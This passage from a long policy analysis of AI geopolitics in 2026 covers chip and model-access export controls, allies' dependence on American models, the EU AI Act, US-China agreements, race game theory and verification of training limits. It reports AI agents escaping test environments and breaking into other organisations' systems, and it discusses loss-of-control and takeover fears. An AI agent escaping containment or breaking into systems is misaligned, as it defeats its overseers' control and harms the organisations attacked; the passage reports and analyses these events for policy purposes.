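| Precision | Low: the same chip can run a hospital's software or a hacker's | High in principle, since a provider can block one user or one request |
| Cost to allies | Licences, delays and lost sales | Sudden loss of a product in daily use |
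| Ease of evasion | Takes money, front companies and physical goods | Can take only a false account |

Chip controls cannot take effect within a weekend, so a newly discovered jailbreak calls for restricting access to the model instead. Chip controls suit a longer contest, because the chips a rival fails to obtain each year add to its shortfall from earlier years. They also work against a rival that trains its own models, which an order restricting access to other developers' models cannot stop.

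The precision of access controls depends on how a government writes them. The June order was broad enough to stop a Canadian from translating a menu. The November rule is narrower because it sets a threshold and excludes recommender systems. Chip controls do less harm to allies at any one moment but last longer. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a complete ban on selling tools there would hurt it far more than the loss of one American model hurt most European users.

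Going by the smuggling estimates, evading chip controls is clearly possible, though harder than using a false account. It also gives longer access, because a smuggled chip works for years unless somebody finds it, while a provider can close a false account the day it notices.

### Checking where a chip is

Governments could look for smuggled chips by sending inspectors or asking owners to report. They could also have the chips answer a signal. In this last method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds for the round trip proves that the chip is within a distance of

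$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km and can't be in mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and answer from somewhere else, or keep the chip offline, which would itself arouse suspicion.

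Nvidia's industry association called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster concedes that they never put this in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. This announcement makes the association's claim of infeasibility hard to maintain.

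The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for letting the department choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so the audits should be random or at very short notice. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, a long time compared with the lead the bill is meant to protect. Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not who rents it, so it could not replace the customer checks in the November rule.

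The act was not yet law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to put it and two other measures in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over limits on chipmaking tools, then direct the administration to impose the limits on foreign companies itself.

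## Countries that depend on foreign models

American chip controls mainly target China, but the export order of June 2026 also affected allies. Five days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, French President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit in Evian that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the ...", it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it. According to National Law Review, he made the remark at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

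### What dependence means

A country depends on a foreign model if losing access would cost it a lot, quickly, before it could find a replacement. For a single user, a rough estimate of the loss is

$$L = v\,(1-f)\,(T-n),$$

where $v$ is the value of the model's work per day, $f$ is the share of that work a fallback can take over at once, $T$ is the number of days until full service returns, and $n$ is the number of days' notice. If the notice is longer than the replacement takes, the loss is zero. A company that gets $100,000 a day from a model and loses it for 18 days without notice or a fallback loses $1.8 million. With a fallback that does 80% of the work, it loses $360,000.

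Ordinary trade rarely creates much dependence in this sense. Canada imports its coffee, but many countries grow it, so if Canada lost one supplier, coffee would cost more but still be available. By contrast, the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all of the top fifty models, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

Customers can normally claim against a supplier that fails to deliver, but the law required the June withdrawal, so they usually had no claim under their contracts. Buying through several cloud companies didn't help either, because the order bound Anthropic and the models disappeared from every platform at once. Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

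### How a central position becomes pressure

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman trace this kind of pressure to how global networks grow. New users gain most by joining where others already are, so networks form around a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

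The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts off foreign access to a service under its jurisdiction. The panopticon effect, in which a state obtains information that passes through such a service, has received less attention. For example, when a foreign bank sends its code and contracts to an American model, they go to a company that American authorities can compel to hand over records.

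Customers can switch frontier AI models more easily than they can leave the networks Farrell and Newman studied. A bank can't leave a payments network unless other banks leave too, but it can change its AI model on its own. The American position therefore depends on having better models, and it weakens as soon as somebody else has one that is good enough.

A state that has cut off everyone can restore access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to face conditions for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar terms in exchange for American chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

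### Four meanings of "sovereign AI"

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. In practice, people use the term for local data, servers, models or ownership, which protect against different risks.

Keeping data at home makes foreign surveillance harder but doesn't stop a foreign supplier from cutting off access to its models. The law professor Geist (2026) argues in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that Canada worried for months about who could read its data and overlooked the risk of losing the best models. Local servers protect against a cut-off only if nobody abroad can withdraw the software on them. A locally trained model keeps working after a foreign order to cut off access, though a foreign company may own its developer. Italy's Five Star Movement wants "state-run" AI to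 escape Big Tech, but Il Foglio argues that local ownership doesn't have to mean state ownership, because private Italian or European firms could also keep data under Italian control.

The vagueness of the term "AI sovereignty" benefits sellers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes AI companies offering sovereignty as a service, with products such as "sovereign" clouds. Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* quotes White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios promising Asian and Pacific governments "AI sovereignty" through packages of American exports.

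Many national projects also start from a foreign model. Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a base from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the UAE's K2 Think uses Qwen as well. National Law Review concludes that such projects don't escape the choice between Washington and Beijing. As a claim about being cut off, this is too strong, because Alibaba can't recall weights that Singapore has already downloaded. Singapore does depend on Alibaba for the next base model, but losing access to that would take much longer to have an effect.

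### A bank in Toronto on 12 June

Suppose a bank in Toronto uses a frontier model to check its software and draft credit reports. The table shows what would have happened that Friday evening under four arrangements.

| What the bank uses | What happens on 12 June | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through an API | It stops, but Anthropic's older models still work | Another cut-off, and a foreign company handling the bank's requests |
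| A US model on the bank's own servers | It keeps running | No updates, or a legal order to stop using it |
| A downloaded Chinese open-weight model | It keeps running | Removable safeguards, uncertain origins, US restrictions |
| A Canadian model | It keeps running | Lower ability, and a supplier that may fail or be sold |

The bank using the API could have gone back to the model it had used the week before, since Fable 5 was only three days old. It could also have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover. Some businesses had already moved live work to the new models and were stopped mid-task. Still, an order against a model that banks had relied on for a year, or against every American developer at once, would be far harder to cope with than the June order.

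An American model can be "hosted locally" in two ways. If an American cloud company runs Fable 5 in a Toronto data centre, a bank's data stays in Canada, but the bank still loses the model when Anthropic has to withdraw it. If the bank holds the weights itself, the US government cannot switch the model off. Open-weight American models are also exempt from US export controls. If the model is closed, the bank's lawyers might still tell it to stop using the weights, because the June letter required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports.

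On 12 June the Chinese option would probably have been DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests. It is good enough for much of a bank's work, but using it carries a less obvious legal risk. National Law Review warns that a company subject to US export law can break that law through the way it uses a Chinese model, and a Toronto bank with a New York branch is exposed to this risk. American officials have also discussed restricting Chinese open models. If they did, the US government could threaten the bank's access to both its main model and its fallback.

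Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping a copy of the weights and the machines to run them, because a hosting service can close as easily as an API. For Kimi K3, released a month later, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Large clusters cost $3 billion to $5 billion per 100,000 chips, so at that rate 64 would cost

$$64 \times \$30{,}000 \text{ to } \$50{,}000 \approx \$1.9 \text{ to } \$3.2 \text{ million}.$$

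A small buyer would probably pay more per chip. A large bank can afford this easily, and a rural hospital can't.

Canada's main developer is Cohere, which the government supports. Cohere's models would have kept working, but Geist doubts that Canada can outspend the largest American companies. A domestic developer also still needs imported chips, and a foreign company can buy it. DeepMind began in London and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

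The cheapest protection is a second supplier that the bank has tested. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model run domestically. They note that a US security memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells American agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

### Which allies got access

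Allies' access to restricted models was uneven before the order. In April the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, while Germany's cybersecurity agency could only talk to Anthropic about it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The countries include Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, and the participants include NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*.

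The order came ten days later. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some members of the programme kept the April model, which the order didn't name, but that Anthropic told ENISA access was no longer possible. The partial reopening on 26 June covered more than 100 organisations in the United States but no foreign government agency.

Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* also relays a report that Washington acted after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Most accounts stress the jailbreak instead, but if this report is right, sharing Mythos with allies helped bring about the order that cut off their access.

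An ally can lose access to a model because of a company's decision as well as a government's. Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July, but ENISA waited until September for Mythos 5 and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The British institute, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials feared a "protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic gave no reason, and neither report shows that Washington asked it to withhold the model.

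### What allied governments said and did

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that he compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis and asked for "redundancy and diversity". The comparison is apt in one respect, because even if each bank plans for its own model failing, regulators have to plan for every bank's model failing at once.

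Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the US response "strictly nationalist". KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give foreign countries or companies access to restricted American models. Macron expected progress within weeks. ENISA got its access separately, through its own talks with Anthropic.

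Europe had already started moving away from American technology before the order, which strengthened the case for doing so. The EU presented a "tech sovereignty" package on 3 June, nine days before the order. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit* also reports that Germany's military has decided against Palantir's AI tools and that its domestic intelligence service is turning to ChapsVision, a much smaller rival.

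### What it would cost to catch up

Britain has strong AI researchers and has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its leading public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, and they conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on course to build its own frontier model. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported chips each.

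Running models domestically costs much less than training them. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that a country could spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build enough capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, and less than $10 million to adapt an open-weight model to its own language. Such a system would let log analysis and code review continue if the country lost access to foreign models. It would not match the newest attack tools, so a state that relied on it alone could face attackers with newer models.

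### What these countries can bargain with

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models there through its market, regional influence or regulation. Some of these countries also control things that American developers need.

The Netherlands has the most obvious leverage through ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan has some through its chip factories. But an American order can stop a model in hours, while a Dutch refusal to sell machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of AI chips and would hurt ASML and Taiwan's factories first. A threat to withhold machines or chips could deter a permanent cut-off, but it would not be credible as a response to an 18-day one.

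Countries with plenty of energy have leverage. The Gulf states can offer power and capital for data centres, and Kenya is using geothermal power to attract one. Europe is in a weaker position because its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. Hosting a data centre doesn't give a country control of the models inside it, although the owner has more to lose in a dispute with the host.

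Talent also reduces dependence on foreign models only slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski quote Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025 alone. This gives other countries a chance to keep people who would once have left, but those people still need chips to do their work.

Joint purchasing looks more promising in the near term, since countries that buy together can ask for terms that one small buyer can't. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy when access stops. Even a month's notice would have prevented the loss in the Toronto example. Geist wants Canada to seek similar guarantees in its trade talks with Washington, with the same security tests for Canadian and American firms and no exclusion by nationality. If Canada can't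 get those terms, Geist wants it to seek priority over other allies. That fallback would undercut joint bargaining, because every ally would want priority.

### The EU's powers over models

The EU has the strongest legal tools of any jurisdiction without a frontier developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

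The European Commission can demand information from a model's provider and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. One set concerned safety and outside testing, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The office is small for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

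Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to be the first big test. In October the European Commission asked both companies about incidents in which their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

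The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answers that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. That makes sense as policy, since a break-in does the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. A court would have to decide whether the text of the Act supports this reading.

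These powers can force a company to answer questions and can keep its model out of Europe, but they can't force an American company to supply a model that Washington has forbidden it to supply. A ban would also deprive European users of the model, the same loss Macron complained of, so the threat works only while the seller wants the European market more than Europe wants the model. The two legal systems could conflict. If Washington repeated the June order today, Anthropic would need an American licence before letting European officials evaluate the model.

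The threat of retaliation also constrains countries that depend on foreign models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A government that controls access to frontier models could carry out such a threat by restricting that access.

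### Whether suppliers need their customers too

The best reason to tolerate dependence on American models is that their developers also depend on foreign customers. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that might shut off at any moment. Foreign customers also have alternatives. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper Chinese models could become the default in much of the world if they were merely good enough. In the weeks after its release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts blame erratic export controls for weakening Washington's campaign to sell American AI.

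The arithmetic supports this view for many private users. If the Toronto bank's model is worth $100,000 a day and a fallback covers 80% of the work, a repeat of the June cut-off every two years would cost the bank an average of $180,000 a year. Spending millions on its own chips to avoid that would be a poor investment. If the cut-off lasted a year and no equal model was for sale anywhere, the bank would lose $7.3 million, and spending millions on chips would look worthwhile.

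The Commerce Department issued the June order even though the company had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreigners. The officials who made the decision didn't bear the lost sales. Commercial pressure may help explain why the order ended after 18 days, but a hospital under attack can't wait that long for lobbying to work.

One shutdown can't show how often others will follow, but Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The next order could also be easier to sustain. According to Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June shutdown so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify foreign users next time, it could cut off only them, and American customers would have much less reason to complain.

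## International agreements between rivals

Allies can bargain with the United States over American models because they buy them. China is a competitor, and an agreement between competitors has to hold even when each side suspects the other of cheating. How much it matters if one side cheats depends on what the agreement covers.

### Use, information, access and development

Some agreements between rivals bar the use of AI for particular tasks. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recounts. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures, and an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends would arguably comply. The commitment is still fairly credible, because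 neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

An information-sharing agreement commits each side to tell the other about accidents and dangers. Either side can lie or stay silent, but the other loses little by listening.

An agreement on access sets out who may have which models, weights or chips. For example, two rivals might promise not to publish the weights of a model that can design pathogens. Everyone would notice if the weights were published, but a quiet transfer to a friendly government would be much harder to detect.

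An agreement on development limits the training of models or the abilities they may have. This is the hardest kind of agreement to verify, and a country that cheated might gain a lead its rival could never make up.

| Agreement on | Example | What each side would have to check | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Humans decide on nuclear weapons | Procedures inside the rival's command system | Faster reactions, at great risk to itself |
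| Information | Reports of AI incidents | Whether the rival reported what happened | Less embarrassment |
| Access | No published weights for models that can design pathogens | Publications, private transfers and thefts | Influence over whoever gets the model |
| Development | A cap on training or ability | Chips, data centres and the work they do | Possibly a decisive lead |

### What governments have agreed so far

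The United States and China reached their main agreement on AI during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's statement, which match almost word for word. The two countries set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

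Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng the weekend before. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed its new name.

Officials reporting an AI accident to a rival government would have a better chance of being believed if both sides had agreed beforehand on what to report and what evidence to send with it. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Beijing and broke into an American bank, much as an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Washington might mistake the break-in for a state attack and retaliate. A prompt call could prevent that, but the caller would have to admit that a Chinese laboratory had lost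 control of its system, and the Americans might think the admission was a cover story.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November, includes companies as well as governments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced that the seven companies at the meeting had signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of eight other countries, including Canada, Japan and the UK, as taking part, but nobody from China.

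According to ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's account of the text, the signatories promise a common framework for testing models for malicious use and loss of control, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers also promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Libnanews points out that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. Most of these promises concern information, and none limits how capable a model may be.

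On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested countries start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

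In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, according to *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). They can help countries agree on the facts, but they have no power over a developer in California or Hangzhou.

### The race as a game

Many people doubt that rivals can ever agree to limit development if they regard AI as a strategic resource. Each country gains by leading, cannot see what the other is doing and fears coming second. A simple game illustrates the argument. Suppose the United States and China are equally matched, and each decides whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and the American one comes first in each cell.

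| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

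Rivals can't rely on each other's promises to hold back, because each side would do better by breaking them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence policy institute, expects China to break such promises. It argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids the obligations, while other countries enforce them as law. This is a reason to refuse a limit on development that nobody can check, but a weak reason to refuse a channel for communicating about incidents, since China would gain very little by misusing one.

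The table also leaves out the possibility that a country loses control of the AI it builds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add this danger to a more detailed model and find that holding back can then serve a country's own interest. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers.

The same risk can go into the simpler game. Suppose each country that races has a 15% chance of losing control, independently of the other, and that this would cost both countries $L$. If both race, the chance that at least one loses control is $1 - 0.85^2$, or about 28%. When China holds back, the United States should hold back too if

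$$6 \geq 10 - 0.15L, \quad \text{so} \quad L \geq 26.7.$$

When China races, holding back is still the better choice if

$$-0.15L \geq 4 - 0.2775L, \quad \text{so} \quad L \geq 31.4.$$

If $L$ is below 26.7, both countries race, as before. Above 31.4, each should hold back whatever the other does. In between, the right choice depends on what each expects of the other. Here are the payoffs when $L$ is 30:

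| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | −4.5, 5.5 |
| **US races** | 5.5, −4.5 | −4.3, −4.3 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that started racing alone would see its payoff fall from 6 to 5.5. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would see its payoff fall from −4.3 to −4.5. A government should therefore hold back if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will. If $L$ were 27, that threshold would be 92%. Inspections could therefore determine whether the two countries race or reach an agreement, but only if both governments already fear losing control almost enough to stop.

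The thresholds also depend heavily on the other numbers. If leading alone were worth 20 instead of 10, $L$ would have to reach 93 before restraint became stable. If the risk of losing control were 5% instead of 15%, $L$ would have to reach 80. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies that leading is worth a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable.

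Treating AI as a strategic resource makes restraint between rivals harder. Leaders who see AI as a source of national power care more about winning. They also guard their laboratories more closely, which protects model weights but keeps rivals from seeing whether they are honoring an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues also model a case in which one country starts ahead. The leader may want to pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* concludes from the model that chip controls cannot end this situation, and that only greater fear of catastrophe in the country behind can. That conclusion is too strong, because the country behind races only while it thinks it can overtake, and a shortage of chips makes overtaking less likely.

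The model's weak point is whether national leaders believe its central assumption, that losing control could harm them more than winning would benefit them. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that fear is growing, but these are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Xi told Trump at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, but he has not offered to stop building it. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

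### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain rivals without trust or a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that a state has reason to fear any rival's bid for superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect threatened states to sabotage the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if that failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and so not make the attempt.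 They think the major powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

In the first game above, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a saboteur succeeds with probability $k$ and leaves the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth $10(1-k)$, which falls below 6 once $k$ exceeds 40%. Sabotage can therefore discourage racing even if it might fail and the leaders don't believe that AI could escape their control.

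*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has some promise because it would slow both sides, but raises two serious objections. The first is that an attack on a data centre could start a war. The second is that if developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The protection that the United States wants for its model weights would push the rivals towards this more dangerous situation. The paper also argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop progress for good, though it might delay the most advanced systems.

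Detection is another problem. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about how close a training run is to a dangerous result. It might strike a harmless project or act too late. A strike also wouldn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This is only one case, but it suggests that a government may decide against a preventive attack even when the danger is plain, and that a rival may count on that restraint.

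### What inspectors could check

Chips are much easier to count than weights or ideas, so most verification proposals start with them. The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A training limit on just these two countries would therefore cover most of the world's capacity, at least at first.

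The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the institute's draft treaty, describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs and on some research. Violators could face sanctions or, as a last resort, the destruction of their data centres. The speaker concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work, and that some of the methods might not be feasible.

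Supporters of such plans point to nuclear arms control. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground explosions, which were undetectable that way. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow likewise limited missile launchers, which satellites could count.

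Satellite images can show a large data centre and roughly how much computing power it has, as at Horinger, but not what the chips are doing. Unlike a missile launcher, which has one purpose, a cluster can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon.

Inspectors inside a data center could learn more. They could monitor or limit the connections between chips, which training uses far more heavily than answering questions does. But this check is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers.

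A hidden cluster would also become more useful each year. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did decades ago, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability has been halving about every eight months. With 5,000 H100s, a country would need about 580 days to finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run. If the trend continued for two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 72 days, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

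The United States and China would also begin with an incomplete count of chips, because some have been smuggled into China. China would have to declare chips it was never supposed to have, and the United States would have to believe the figure.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants coordination with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. One of the later stages is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei compares it to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, but The New Indian Express objects that outsiders cannot measure the rate of self-improvement. Even a full pause might be easier to verify, because a data centre that is supposed to be idle should use very little electricity. This advantage would disappear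 if customers still needed the data centre to run existing models.

Each side would also have to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable secrets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to develop verification technology for parties that distrust each other. Ideally, these tools would prove that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing the model. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also wants the US to use its dialogue with China to prepare for verification and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. This seems sensible, since governments can test the tools before deciding whether they want a treaty.

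### Companies that want to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the strongest calls for limits came from the companies building the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. It also cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

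His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because competitors are generally not allowed to make such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

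In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Instead, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop a better one, though it may use the model for safety and security research during that time.

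Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see training begin, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Embedded evaluators with that sort of access could confirm when training started, which would partly answer the objection. But evaluators invited by Anthropic can reassure its American competitors more easily than they can the Chinese government.

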